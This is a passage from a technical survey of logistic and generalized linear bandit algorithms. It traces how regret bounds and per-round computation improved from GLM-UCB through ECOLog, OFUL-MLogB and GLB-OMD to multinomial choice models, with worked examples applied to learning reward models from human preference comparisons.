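Here $\eta$ is a step size and $a_t$ is the squared error in the predicted score. The term $b_t$ comes from the randomness of the label and has mean zero. The term $u_t$ comes from the length of the step, and its sum grows only logarithmically. The constant $\beta$ is a lower bound on the slope anywhere between the estimate and the truth. Since the estimate could be anywhere in the allowed region, $\beta$ has to be below the smallest slope there. Zhang and colleagues set it to $1/(2+2e^S)$, roughly $1/(2\kappa)$.

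Over many rounds, the sum of the $b_t$ can reach about $2\sqrt{\tau\sum a_t}$, where $\tau$ is a logarithmic factor. The second term has to cancel this, and the inequality

$$2\sqrt{\tau\textstyle\sum a_t} \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\textstyle\sum a_t + \tfrac{4\tau}{\beta}$$

shows that it can, at the price of a remainder of $4\tau/\beta$. A small $\beta$ thus makes the confidence set large. It enters the regret a second time when the proof converts distances measured with the scaled matrix into scores. The result is of order $d\sqrt T/\beta$, and therefore of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$. Zhang and colleagues state it as $d\sqrt T$ because they count $\beta$ as a constant.

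GLOC uses a more general method. It runs an online learner, records the score $s_t=z_t^\top\theta_t$ that the learner predicted in each round, and fits those scores by least squares, which needs only running sums. The least-squares solution is the centre of the confidence set. The fit averages out some of the movement that the long steps cause, but the set's squared radius still grows with $\kappa^2$, and the regret bound is again of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$.

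For both algorithms, the computation per round is constant in $t$. Each needs memory of order $d^2$, and a standard formula updates the inverse matrix in order $d^2$ operations. Mhammedi and Gatmiry (2022), in *Quasi-Newton Steps for Efficient Online Exp-Concave Optimization*, report that projections take at least order $d^3$ operations. For 4,096 features, $d^3$ is about 69 billion, so the computation per round can be too much for a language model's features even though it doesn't grow with $t$.

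Jun and colleagues compared GLOC and OL2M with UCB-GLM, a method that refits every round, in simulations with 10 features and 3,000 rounds. They found no statistically significant difference in regret when the logistic model held, and UCB-GLM took much longer to run. This is encouraging for one-pass updates, but the test was easy because the weights and the options all had length 1, which kept scores between −1 and 1 and $\kappa$ at most about 5. Jun and colleagues also tuned the width of each method's confidence set instead of using the theoretical one. The experiment therefore did not test how the methods perform when $\kappa$ is in the hundreds.

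### Using the local slope

Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, removed $\kappa$ from the main term for methods that refit. They started from the smallest and largest slopes in the GLM-UCB proof. No single option can have both, because the slope is smallest when the outcome is most certain and largest when both outcomes are equally likely. Where the slope is small, scores are hard to estimate, but an error in the score also changes the probability very little.

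To use this, a proof has to relate the slope at the estimated score to the slope at the true one, and self-concordance makes that possible. The slope $\dot\sigma$ of the logistic function changes at rate $\ddot\sigma = \dot\sigma(1-2\sigma)$, so $|\ddot\sigma|\le\dot\sigma$. It follows that for any two scores $s$ and $s'$

$$\dot\sigma(s') \le e^{|s-s'|}\,\dot\sigma(s).$$

If an estimated gap is within 0.5 of the true gap, the slopes of the logistic function at the two gaps differ by a factor of at most 1.65, whether the true gap is 0 or 10.

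A label with choice probability $q$ has variance $q(1-q)$, which equals the slope, so labels are least noisy where the curvature is smallest. Earlier proofs had used a single noise bound for all labels. Faury and colleagues proved a new inequality that bounds the total noise, $\sum\varepsilon_i z_i$, measured against the curvature matrix at the true weights. With suitable regularization, the bound is of order $\sqrt{d\log t}$, without any factor of $\kappa$.

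The resulting confidence set contains every allowed $\theta$ that satisfies

$$\big\|G_t(\theta)-G_t(\hat\theta)\big\|_{H_t^{-1}(\theta)} \le \gamma_t, \qquad G_t(\theta)=\sum_{i<t}\sigma(z_i^\top\theta)\,z_i+\lambda\theta .$$

The subscript means that the length of the difference is measured using $H_t^{-1}(\theta)$, the inverse of the curvature matrix with its slopes evaluated at $\theta$. For each candidate $\theta$, the test compares the probabilities for past rounds under $\theta$ with those under the refit, allowing for as much noise as there would be if $\theta$ were correct. The set is not an ellipse, because this matrix changes with $\theta$.

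Self-concordance turns this into a bound on the distance between $\theta$ and $\hat\theta$, with an extra factor of $1+2S$. For scores up to $S=5$, that factor is 11, compared with about 150 in the older analysis. At $S=10$, the factors are 21 and 22,000.

Faury and colleagues built two algorithms on this set. Logistic-UCB-1 has regret of order $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$, which confirms that the square root Filippi and colleagues had suggested was justified. Logistic-UCB-2 has regret of order

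$$d\sqrt T + \kappa d^2 .$$

The two terms come from a bound on the prediction error, which has two parts. One is the local slope multiplied by the remaining uncertainty, and its sum over all rounds grows like $\sqrt T$. The other contains $\kappa$ but multiplies the square of the uncertainty, so its sum grows only logarithmically. With $\kappa=1{,}000$, 10 features and 10 billion rounds, the new bound is about 1.1 million, compared with 1 billion for GLM-UCB, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

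Both GLM-UCB and these algorithms estimate the weights by maximum likelihood. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalized Linear Bandits* that the $\kappa$ in the 2010 bound came from a loose analysis, not from the estimator. The better bound required more computation. Logistic-UCB-2 has to solve non-convex optimization problems under constraints that grow in number every round, so it is even slower than an ordinary refit.

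### Steep and flat regions

Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2020) improved on the $d\sqrt T$ bound in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*. They proved that the regret of their algorithm, OFULog, is of order $d\sqrt{T/\kappa_*}$ in the long run, where $\kappa_*$ is one over the slope at the best option. If the best option succeeds 99.3% of the time, $\kappa_*$ is 150, compared with 4 if it succeeds half the time, and the bound is about six times smaller. Nonlinearity can therefore lower regret, although earlier bounds had treated it only as an obstacle.

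A rough calculation shows why. After many rounds the learner mostly picks options close to the best one, each of which adds curvature $1/\kappa_*$. Its uncertainty about their scores is then of order $\sqrt{\kappa_*/T}$, which is larger in a flat region. But each unit of error in the score loses only $1/\kappa_*$ in probability. Over $T$ rounds the loss is

$$T\times\frac{1}{\kappa_*}\times\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_*}{T}}=\sqrt{\frac{T}{\kappa_*}} .$$

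Near 50–50 the learner gets more information per round, but its mistakes cost more, and the second effect is stronger.

Abeille and colleagues also proved a lower bound for options on the unit sphere that matches OFULog's long-run rate up to logarithmic factors. For any true weights, there are slightly different weights that change the best option but leave the outcomes looking almost the same. Once $T$ is at least $d^2\kappa_*$, no method can have regret of a smaller order than $d\sqrt{T/\kappa_*}$ under both sets of weights.

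A flat region helps only if regret is measured as lost probability. If regret is lost score, as in the work of Li and colleagues on reward models, the factor $1/\kappa_*$ drops out of the calculation and the result is $\sqrt{\kappa_* T}$, so flatness hurts. Comparisons can avoid this problem because the slope depends on the difference between the two responses' scores. Two equally good responses give a nearly even choice, where the slope is steep, however high they both score.

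A flat region is also harmful where the answer is almost always no, because the learner learns little from an option there and gives up a large chance of a yes each time it tries one. Abeille and colleagues call such options "detrimental arms". If the best option has a positive score, detrimental arms include every option with a score of −1 or less (at most a 27% chance of a yes). A second term in the regret measures how often the learner tries them. This term is of order $d^2+dm$ if there are $m$ detrimental arms and $d^3$ if the options fill a unit ball, neither of which depends on $\kappa$. In the worst case it is still of order $\kappa d^2$.

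OFULog requires a non-convex search, so Abeille and colleagues also gave a more practical version, OFULog-r. Its confidence set contains all weights whose total loss on past data is not much higher than that of the refit weights. This set is convex, and the regret guarantees stay the same. In every round, the learner still has to solve one optimization problem per option, each using the complete history.

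### The position in 2021

The table below combines the computational requirements that Faury and colleagues listed in 2022 with the bounds above. $K$ is the number of options, and all entries omit constants and logarithms.

| Method | Regret | Time for round $T$ | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-UCB | $\kappa d\sqrt T$ | $d^2K+d^2T$ | Grows with $T$ |
| OL2M, GLOC | $\kappa d\sqrt T$ | $d^2K$, plus any projection | $d^2$ |
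| Logistic-UCB-2 | $d\sqrt T+\kappa d^2$ | Grows with $T$ | Grows with $T$ |
| OFULog-r | $d\sqrt{T/\kappa_*}$, plus up to $\kappa d^2$ | $d^2KT$ | Grows with $T$ |

The 2020 confidence set cannot be put around the estimate from OL2M or GLOC, because its proof requires the gradients of all past losses to cancel at the estimate, which is true of a full refit but not of a one-pass estimate. The set also requires the slopes of all past comparisons at each candidate $\theta$, so checking whether one candidate belongs to it takes time proportional to $t$. A better analysis alone would not fix the fast methods either, because $\kappa$ appears in their update as well as in the proof.

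Replacing $1/\kappa$ in the update with the slope at the current estimate is risky because early estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose the true gap for a pair is 5 and the current estimate is 0. The update would use a slope of 0.25 when the true slope is 0.0066, so one comparison would count as about 38. Unlike a refit, a one-pass method could not correct this error later. The matrix would then overstate the information collected, later steps would be too short, and the confidence set could exclude the true weights.

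Self-concordance guarantees that the recorded slopes are nearly right only if the estimate is close to the truth. The learner needs a valid confidence set to know that the estimate is close, but that set depends on the slopes. Abeille and colleagues described it as an open question whether a method could achieve optimal regret with constant computation per round. ECOLog, published in 2022, was the first method to resolve the circular dependence between the slopes and the confidence set.

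## Logistic bandits from 2022 to 2025: constant-time updates that match a full refit

ECOLog (Faury et al., 2022) measures uncertainty with the local slopes of the logistic function, as the refit methods of 2020 do, but it records each slope only once, when the comparison arrives. Two later algorithms, OFUL-MLogB (2023) and GLB-OMD (2025), replaced its inner optimization with a formula and removed its warm-up phase. All three have long-run regret of order $d\sqrt{T/\kappa_*}$, ignoring logarithms and the size of the weights. OFULog-r had already reached that rate, but it had to reprocess the full history in every round.

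### ECOLog: the newest loss exactly, the past as a quadratic

After each comparison, ECOLog computes

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\Big\{\ell_t(\theta)+\frac{1}{2\eta}\|\theta-\theta_t\|^2_{H_t}\Big\},\qquad H_{t+1}=H_t+\dot\sigma(z_t^\top\theta_{t+1})\,z_tz_t^\top .$$

Here $\|v\|_H^2$ means $v^\top Hv$, $\Theta$ is the set of allowed weights and $\eta$ is a step size. The first term is the exact loss of the newest comparison. The second replaces all earlier losses with a penalty for moving away from the current estimate, which is heaviest in directions where $H_t$ is large. Updates that balance the newest loss, or an approximation of it, against such a penalty are forms of online mirror descent.

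The sum of many logistic losses is close to a quadratic near its minimum, so a quadratic can replace it with little error. But if the person chose the first response, a single loss is almost flat at large positive scores and almost linear at large negative ones, and no quadratic fits both ends. Faury and colleagues therefore kept the newest loss exact.

ECOLog takes the slope at the new estimate $\theta_{t+1}$, not at the old one, because the error analysis needs it there. Let $D$ be the most that the score of any option or pair can vary within $\Theta$. By self-concordance, for any allowed $\theta$,

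$$\ell_t(\theta^*)\ \ge\ \ell_t(\theta)+g_t(\theta)^\top(\theta^*-\theta)+\frac{\dot\sigma(z_t^\top\theta)}{2+D}\big(z_t^\top(\theta^*-\theta)\big)^2 .$$

Set $\theta=\theta_{t+1}$ and $\eta=1+D/2$. Because $\theta_{t+1}$ minimizes the update's objective, this gives

$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\|^2_{H_{t+1}}\le\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|^2_{H_t}+2\eta\big(\ell_t(\theta^*)-\ell_t(\theta_{t+1})\big)-\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\|^2_{H_t}.$$

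The squared term in the lower bound is what turns $H_t$ into $H_{t+1}$ on the left, and its slope is the one at $\theta_{t+1}$.

The same inequality also handles overcounting, because the bound depends on the curvature of the loss all the way from the estimate to the truth. In the earlier example, with a true gap of 5 and an estimate of 0, the recorded slope is 38 times the true one. But the relevant average of the curvature between 0 and 5 is 58% of the curvature at 0, so for the bound the recorded slope is too large by a factor of only 1.7. The step size $\eta$ allows for this excess. With scores between $-S$ and $S$, $D$ is $2S$ and $\eta$ is $1+S$, which is 6 for $S=5$, whereas $\kappa$ is about 150.

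The remaining step is to bound the sum of $\ell_s(\theta^*)-\ell_s(\theta_{s+1})$ over all rounds. This is awkward because $\theta_{s+1}$ is already fitted to the label of round $s$, so it often fits that label better than the true weights $\theta^*$ do. Faury and colleagues compare both $\theta^*$ and $\theta_{s+1}$ with an estimate that includes a loss for each of the two possible answers, so it does not depend on which one the person gave. The differences in loss between $\theta^*$ and this label-free estimate add up to order $\log t$, by a version of their 2020 noise inequality. Those between the label-free estimate and $\theta_{s+1}$ add up to order $d\log t$, but only if the slopes at those two estimates are similar.

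### The warm-up phase

ECOLog's warm-up phase makes the slopes similar. For $\tau$ rounds, the algorithm ignores reward and picks the option it has the least information about. It then does one full refit on the results and uses a confidence set around the estimate as $\Theta$, treating every slope as $1/\kappa$ when it computes the set. If the warm-up is long enough, no option's score varies by more than 1 within $\Theta$, so the slopes for any one option differ by a factor of at most $e$, about 2.7.

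The phase must last $\tau=\kappa S^6\gamma^2$ rounds, where $\gamma$ grows with $d$ and $\log T$. The factor $\kappa S^6$ alone is about 2.3 million when $S=5$. Faury and colleagues acknowledge that the phase would have lasted longer than their experiments.

An adaptive version therefore avoids forced exploration. In each round, the algorithm computes the estimate that each possible answer would produce. The round fails the check if the slope at the label-free estimate is more than twice the slope at either of these estimates. The algorithm then stores the round separately instead of making the usual update. It refits the stored rounds and uses the result to shrink $\Theta$, which makes later failures rarer. The check covers both possible answers because a rule based on the actual answer would keep some outcomes and drop others, biasing the data. At most on the order of $\kappa$ rounds can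 be stored. In the published experiments, no round failed the check, so the algorithm ran as a pure one-pass method.

A warm-up would not have helped OL2M or GLOC, because their updates use the same worst-case constant however close the estimate is to the true parameter.

Both versions of ECOLog have regret of order

$$S\,d\sqrt{T/\kappa_*}\,\log T+S^6\kappa d^2(\log T)^2 .$$

The first term has the optimal dependence on $d$, $T$ and $\kappa_*$ up to logarithms. The second does not grow with $\sqrt T$, but with $S=5$ and 10 features it is about 234 million before the logarithms. Since regret cannot exceed $T$, the bound is uninformative for at least that many rounds. The simulations are better evidence for ordinary use. With 20 options, two features and parameters set as the theory prescribes, the adaptive version was the only method tested that had both low regret and a low running time.

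The exact loss has no closed-form minimizer, so ECOLog needs an iterative solver, which takes on the order of $d^2(\log(1/\varepsilon))^2$ operations to get within $\varepsilon$ of the answer. With $\varepsilon=1/t$, the time per update grows like $(\log t)^2$. That factor is about 190 after a million rounds, far less than the million losses a refit would process.

### OFUL-MLogB: a formula in place of the solver

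Zhang and Sugiyama, in *Online (Multinomial) Logistic Bandit*, published in 2023, removed the solver. Their algorithm OFUL-MLogB also handles more than two possible outcomes, but with two it replaces the newest loss by its second-order expansion at the current estimate:

$$\tilde\ell_t(\theta_t+\Delta)=\ell_t(\theta_t)+\Delta^\top g_t(\theta_t)+\tfrac12\,\dot\sigma(z_t^\top\theta_t)\,(z_t^\top\Delta)^2 .$$

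Here $\Delta$ is the change in the weights. Everything in the update is now quadratic. Let $\tilde H_t=H_t+\eta\,\dot\sigma(z_t^\top\theta_t)\,z_tz_t^\top$. The solution is a single step, followed by a projection if the step leaves the allowed set:

$$\theta'=\theta_t-\eta\tilde H_t^{-1}g_t(\theta_t),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\|\theta\|\le S}\|\theta-\theta'\|^2_{\tilde H_t}.$$

Since $\tilde H_t$ differs from $H_t$ by a multiple of $z_tz_t^\top$, the Sherman–Morrison formula gives its inverse without a new matrix inversion. Writing $s=z_t^\top\theta_t$, the step becomes

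$$\theta'=\theta_t+\frac{\eta\,\big(y_t-\sigma(s)\big)}{1+\eta\,\dot\sigma(s)\,z_t^\top H_t^{-1}z_t}\;H_t^{-1}z_t .$$

With a single feature, $z=1$ and $\eta=1$, this update is Glicko's rule without the factor $g$, and $1/H$ corresponds to the rating variance. The matrix version also keeps off-diagonal entries, which Glicko lacks.

A first-order expansion would be even simpler, but it ignores how a comparison's gradient shrinks as the estimate moves toward the observed choice. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) explains that a first-order update uses the gradient at the old estimate, while minimizing the exact loss in effect uses the gradient at the new one. Suppose there is one feature, $H=\eta=1$, the current weight is 0 and the feature difference is 4. If the person chooses the first response, the first-order update raises the weight to 2 and the score to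 8, which moves the predicted probability from 50% to 99.97% after a single choice. Minimizing the exact loss gives 88%, and the second-order update gives 83%.

In the proof, replacing the exact loss with an expansion adds an error to the inequality above. With a second-order expansion, this error is proportional to the square of the distance that the estimate moves. The term $-\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\|^2_{H_t}$, which the analysis of ECOLog had not used, can then cancel it if $\lambda$ is large enough. With a first-order expansion, the error is proportional to the distance itself, which is larger than its square for small moves, so the term cannot cancel it.

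Zhang and Sugiyama also removed the warm-up by replacing the label-free estimate in the proof with an average of the predicted probabilities over a Gaussian distribution centred on $\theta_t$. This average can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, which would make the loss unbounded, so the proof has to keep it away from both values. Doing so adds a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$ to the regret.

In simulations with two features, 20 options, $S=5$ and two outcomes, OFUL-MLogB took 3.9 seconds, adaptive ECOLog 9.8 seconds and the refit method Logistic-UCB-1 789 seconds. OL2M was the fastest at 3.0 seconds. OFUL-MLogB had similar regret to ECOLog despite its simpler update.

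### Two updates by hand

Let the two features be politeness and detail, and set $\lambda=\eta=1$. Both weights start at zero, $H_1$ is the identity matrix, and no projection will be needed. In the first comparison, the first response is one unit more polite and equally detailed, so $z=(1,0)$, and the person prefers it. The predicted chance was 0.5 and the slope 0.25. The formula gives

$$\theta_2=\frac{0.5}{1+0.25}\,(1,0)=(0.4,\,0).$$

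The slope at the new score of 0.4 is 0.240, so the politeness entry of $H$ rises to 1.240. The detail entry stays at 1.

In the second comparison, the first response is one unit more polite but one unit less detailed, so $z=(1,-1)$, and the person rejects it. The model had given it a score of 0.4 and a 59.9% chance of winning. Dividing each entry of $z$ by the matching entry of $H$ gives $H_2^{-1}z=(0.806,-1)$, and $z^\top H_2^{-1}z=1.806$. The update is

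$$\theta_3=(0.4,\,0)-\frac{0.599}{1+0.240\times1.806}\,(0.806,\,-1)\approx(0.063,\,0.418).$$

The loss counts against politeness and in favour of detail. The politeness weight moves less because an earlier comparison already provided information about it. Finally, $H$ gains 0.242, the slope at the new score, in both diagonal entries and $-0.242$ in the off-diagonal entries. The off-diagonal change reflects that the second comparison tested the two features together.

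The table compares this result with three alternatives.

| Method | After one comparison | After two |
|---|---|---|
| Full refit with penalty $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$ | (0.401, 0) | (0.069, 0.414) |
| Newest loss exact, as in ECOLog | (0.401, 0) | (0.067, 0.414) |
| Second-order expansion | (0.400, 0) | (0.063, 0.418) |
| First-order expansion | (0.500, 0) | (−0.004, 0.622) |

The second-order update gives both weights to within 0.01 of the refit, while the first-order update overestimates the weight on detail by about 50%. The order of the comparisons still matters a little, as it does with Elo ratings. With the second-order update, processing the two comparisons in reverse gives weights of about (0.075, 0.408).

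The proofs require a step size larger than 1. With $S=1$ they use $\eta=2$, and the same two comparisons then lead to about (0.072, 0.728), because a larger $\eta$ gives each new comparison more weight relative to earlier ones. The proofs also use a much larger $\lambda$, which offsets this by slowing the early updates.

### GLB-OMD and the mix loss

GLB-OMD, from the 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, uses the same second-order update with $\eta=1+S$ for yes-or-no outcomes. It needs no warm-up and removes the extra $\sqrt{\log T}$. The gain comes from a different way to bound the sum of $\ell_s(\theta^*)-\ell_s(\theta_{s+1})$, based on a quantity called the mix loss:

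$$m_s=-\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P_s}\big[e^{-\ell_s(\theta)}\big].$$

For a comparison, $e^{-\ell_s(\theta)}$ is the probability of the person's choice under weights $\theta$. The mix loss therefore averages this probability over a distribution of weights $P_s$ and takes the negative logarithm. Zhang and colleagues let $P_s$ be a Gaussian centred on $\theta_s$ with covariance $\tfrac32\eta H_s^{-1}$. $P_s$ is used only in the proof, so the algorithm never samples from it.

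The first half of the proof compares the truth with the mix loss. Multiply together, over all rounds, the ratios

$$\frac{\text{average probability of the observed choice under }P_s}{\text{true probability of the observed choice}} .$$

Suppose the true chance of choosing the first response is 0.9 and the average under $P_s$ is 0.6. The ratio is $0.6/0.9$ with probability 0.9 and $0.4/0.1$ with probability 0.1, so its expected value is $0.6+0.4=1$. The same cancellation happens for any other numbers, provided $P_s$ was fixed before the person answered. The product thus behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. It starts at 1, and a standard inequality for such processes says that the chance of it ever reaching $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

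$$\sum_s\ell_s(\theta^*)-\sum_s m_s\le\ln(1/\delta)\quad\text{at every round.}$$

For $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is only 3, however many comparisons have arrived. The argument holds even if the system uses all the earlier answers to choose each pair.

The second half of the proof compares the mix loss with the loss at the updated estimate. For any distribution, the mix loss is at most the average of $\ell_s$ under that distribution plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution is from $P_s$. The proof uses the Gaussian $P_s$ with its mean moved to $\theta_{s+1}$. The divergence is then $\|\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s\|^2_{H_s}/(3\eta)$, and averaging the loss over this Gaussian instead of evaluating it at $\theta_{s+1}$ adds at most $3d\eta\ln(2+t/(2\lambda))$ in total. After multiplication by $2\eta$, the divergences cancel two thirds of the negative movement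 term, and the remaining third covers the error of the second-order expansion.

These pieces give a confidence set of all $\theta$ with $\|\theta-\theta_t\|_{H_t}\le\beta_t$, where for yes-or-no outcomes

$$\beta_t^2=4\lambda S^2+2\eta\ln\frac1\delta+6d\eta^2\ln\Big(2+\frac{t}{2\lambda}\Big).$$

The prescribed $\lambda$ is $14d\eta$ unless $S$ is more than about nine times $d$. The radius does not depend on $\kappa$. The set is an ellipsoid, so checking a candidate takes the same time at every round. The proof uses little that is specific to the logistic function and also covers outcomes such as counts.

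A radius that doesn't depend on $\kappa$ can still be large. Suppose there are 10 features, $S=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, and the two options in each comparison are almost equally likely to be preferred and differ by one unit in a single feature, which rotates from one comparison to the next. After 10,000 comparisons, $\beta_t$ is 43 and the set extends about 1.9 in each direction from the estimate. The set adds nothing at this point, because the assumptions already limit every weight to at most 1. After a million comparisons, the set extends 0.34 in each direction, while a standard 95% interval for one weight from a full refit on the same data would extend about 0.012. That interval has a weaker guarantee, because it covers only one weight at one time, but the difference in width still shows how conservative the constants are.

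The match with a full refit is also incomplete in the theory. GLB-OMD's regret bound is

$$d\,S\sqrt{S^2+\log T}\,\sqrt{\frac{T\log T}{\kappa_*}}+\kappa d^2S^2\log T\,(S^2+\log T).$$

This bound matches the best bounds for refitting in its dependence on $T$, $d$ and $\kappa_*$. Its leading term still grows roughly like $S^2$ when $S$ is large, while the leading term for OFUGLB, a 2024 refit method, has no such factor. Zhang and colleagues attribute this dependence on $S$ to the one-pass update. They suggest that a warm-up might reduce it, as *Improved Online Confidence Bounds for Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (Lee and Oh, 2025) reported for choices among several options. But they question that paper's proof, which relies on an inequality between two Gaussian integrals that need not hold.

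Zhang and colleagues tested GLB-OMD on simulated logistic bandits with $\kappa$ equal to 21, 137 and 963. OFUGLB had the lowest regret, and GLB-OMD's was modestly higher. GLOC was fastest but had relatively large regret. GLB-OMD did about as well as ECOLog or slightly better, in less time. When the outcomes were counts, GLB-OMD finished 3,000 rounds in under a second, while OFUGLB took 2,783 seconds at $S=3$ and 7,568 at $S=9$. Much of OFUGLB's time goes into its confidence set, so someone who only wants to refit a reward model would save less time by switching to GLB-OMD.

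These tests set $\lambda=d$ for the online methods instead of the value the theory prescribes. For 10 features and $S=5$, the theory sets $\lambda$ to 840, which adds as much curvature in one direction as 3,360 nearly even comparisons. The tests therefore support the update rule more directly than the guarantee.

### Constant in time, not in the number of features

"Constant" computation means that the time per update does not depend on $t$. As with OL2M and GLOC, the step still takes time of order $d^2$ and any projection takes order $d^3$, with memory of order $d^2$.

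With many features, removing ECOLog's logarithmic factor can therefore save less computation than the projection requires. At $d=4{,}096$ and a million comparisons, ECOLog's $d^2(\log t)^2$ is about a twentieth of the projection's $d^3$. But OFUL-MLogB and GLB-OMD need a projection only when the step leaves the allowed ball, and Zhang and Sugiyama note that ECOLog's approximate solver can compute it in order $d^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ operations.

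Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2025), in *A Simple, Optimal and Efficient Algorithm for Online Exp-Concave Optimization*, reduce the number of projections instead. Their method, LightONS, lets the internal weights wander outside the allowed set and applies the expensive projection only when they leave a larger ball, for example one twice as wide. A cheap rescaling keeps the weights it actually uses within bounds. Put into GLB-OMD, it keeps the same order of regret and limits the projection work over $T$ rounds to about

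$$d^3\min\{\sqrt{\kappa dT}\,\log\kappa,\;T\}.$$

With $\kappa=150$ and a million comparisons, this corresponds to roughly 190,000 projections for 10 features. For 4,096 features the minimum is $T$, so the bound does not guarantee any saving until there are many more comparisons. Both approaches still use the $d\times d$ matrix, and avoiding it would require an approximation such as matrix sketching.

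### Guarantees and assumptions

The table lists the order of each leading regret term, omitting $S$. $K$ is the number of options. RS-GLinCB, from 2024, refits only when enough new information has arrived.

| Method | Leading regret term | Time for round $t$ | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFUGLB (refit every round) | $d\log T\sqrt{T/\kappa_*}$ | Grows with $t$ | Grows with $t$ |
| RS-GLinCB (occasional refits) | $d\log T\sqrt{T/\kappa_*}$ | $(\log t)^2$ on average, up to $t$ | Grows with $t$ |
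| ECOLog | $d\log T\sqrt{T/\kappa_*}$ | $d^2K+d^2(\log t)^2$ | $d^2$, plus warm-up or set-aside rounds |
| OFUL-MLogB | $d(\log T)^{3/2}\sqrt{T/\kappa_*}$ | $d^2K+d^3$ | $d^2$ |
| GLB-OMD | $d\log T\sqrt{T/\kappa_*}$ | $d^2K+d^3$ | $d^2$ |

RS-GLinCB shows that occasional refits can also take little compute per round on average. A one-pass method is better when the system cannot keep the data or when an occasional slow round is unacceptable.

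The guarantees for the three one-pass methods assume that the features are known and fixed. If a developer changes the network that produces them, $H$ still describes the old features. A system that stored its comparisons could recompute the features and refit, but a one-pass system no longer has the responses.

The developer must also know a bound $S$ on the length of the true weight vector. This bound determines the allowed set, the step size, $\lambda$ and the radius. If $S$ is too small, the projection can keep the estimate from reaching the true vector. If $S$ is too large, the steps become noisier and the confidence set wider.

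The logistic model also has to be correct. The fair-game argument divides by the probability of each choice under the true weights, so it is sensitive to upsets. Suppose the true weights give a response a 99% chance of winning, but annotators' mistakes reduce this to 95%. If the average under $P_s$ is 90%, the expected ratio is $0.95\times0.9/0.99+0.05\times0.1/0.01$, or about 1.36 instead of 1. The product then tends to grow, and the bound of $\ln(1/\delta)$ no longer follows. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) adapts the GLB-OMD analysis to feedback that an adversary has partly corrupted.

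Finally, the weights must stay constant over time. Lee and Oh (2026), in *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent*, relax this requirement by multiplying the accumulated curvature by a factor slightly below 1 before adding each new slope. With a factor of 0.999, a comparison's contribution halves after about 700 rounds, so the steps never become too short to follow a change. The update still takes order $d^3$ time and $d^2$ memory. With discounting, the product of ratios is generally no longer a fair game, so they had to replace that part of the proof. If the total drift in the weights is fixed, their regret bound grows like $T^{3/4}$ instead of $\sqrt T$ and contains a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$.

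## Choices among more than two options, 2019 to 2026

The updates described so far use choices between two responses. One-pass updates can also use a person's favourite among several responses, or a ranking of them all. A favourite from a larger set provides little more information about the reward model's weights than a choice between two, while a full ranking provides much more.

### The multinomial logit model

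The economist Daniel McFadden used the multinomial logit model in the 1970s to study choices such as where to live. If a person sees a set $A$ of options with feature vectors $x_i$, the model gives option $i$ the probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{x_i^\top\theta}}{\sum_{j\in A}e^{x_j^\top\theta}} .$$

With two options, dividing the top and bottom by the numerator gives $1/(1+e^{-z^\top\theta})=\sigma(z^\top\theta)$, where $z=x_1-x_2$. This is the Bradley-Terry model.

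In the model, the ratio of two options' probabilities of being chosen depends only on their own scores, which is unrealistic when a set contains near-copies. Suppose two very different responses each win half the time, and a developer adds a near-copy of the first. The model then predicts that each of the three will win a third of the time, but the second would presumably still win about half the time, because the people who preferred it would still choose it. Several samples from one language model can easily include near-copies.

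Two different bandit problems use the multinomial logistic model. In the first, the learner tries one option and sees one of $K$ outcomes. For example, a shop recommends a product and the customer buys it, saves it or leaves. Each outcome has its own weight vector, so there are $Kd$ weights to learn. In the second, which is the version needed for reward models, a person picks one option from a set, and a single vector of $d$ weights scores every option. *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (Boudart, Gaillard and Rudi, 2026) argues that neither problem reduces easily to the other.

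### One option with several outcomes

Amani and Thrampoulidis introduced the problem with several outcomes in *UCB-based Algorithms for Multinomial Logistic Regression Bandits* (2021). Each outcome has a known reward, and $R$ is the norm of the reward vector. Their practical algorithm has regret of order $RKd\sqrt{\kappa T}$, and its computation per round grows over time. The general form of OFUL-MLogB lowered the regret to order $RKd\sqrt T$ with constant computation per round.

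Boudart and colleagues achieved a regret bound of $Rd\sqrt{KT/\kappa_*}$, also with constant computation, when the number of options is finite. They proved a lower bound of the same order, so the result can be improved only by logarithmic factors. They define $\kappa_*$ so that $R^2/\kappa_*$ is the variance of the reward at the best option. Regret is therefore low when that option nearly always produces the same outcome, as in the two-outcome case. With six outcomes and $\kappa_*=150$, the new bound is 30 times smaller than the previous one. Like the first version of ECOLog, the algorithm needs a warm-up phase.

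### The update for a choice from a set

Let $c$ be the option the person chose, and let $\bar x=\sum_i p_ix_i$ be the average feature vector, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The loss is $-\ln p_c$. Its gradient is $\bar x-x_c$, and its second derivative is

$$V(\theta)=\sum_{i\in A}p_i\,(x_i-\bar x)(x_i-\bar x)^\top .$$

This matrix measures how widely the features spread around their average. With two options it equals $p_1p_2\,zz^\top$, the curvature of a single comparison. The matrix does not depend on which option the person picks, as Lee and Oh (2026) point out in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Logit Model with Applications to Best Assortment Identification*.

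The one-pass update has the same form as for two outcomes:

$$\theta'=\theta_t-\eta\,\big(H_t+\eta V_t(\theta_t)\big)^{-1}(\bar x-x_c),\qquad H_{t+1}=H_t+V_t(\theta_{t+1}).$$

Projecting $\theta'$ onto the allowed set gives $\theta_{t+1}$. The update takes time of order $Kd^3$ and memory of order $d^2$, regardless of how many choices came before.

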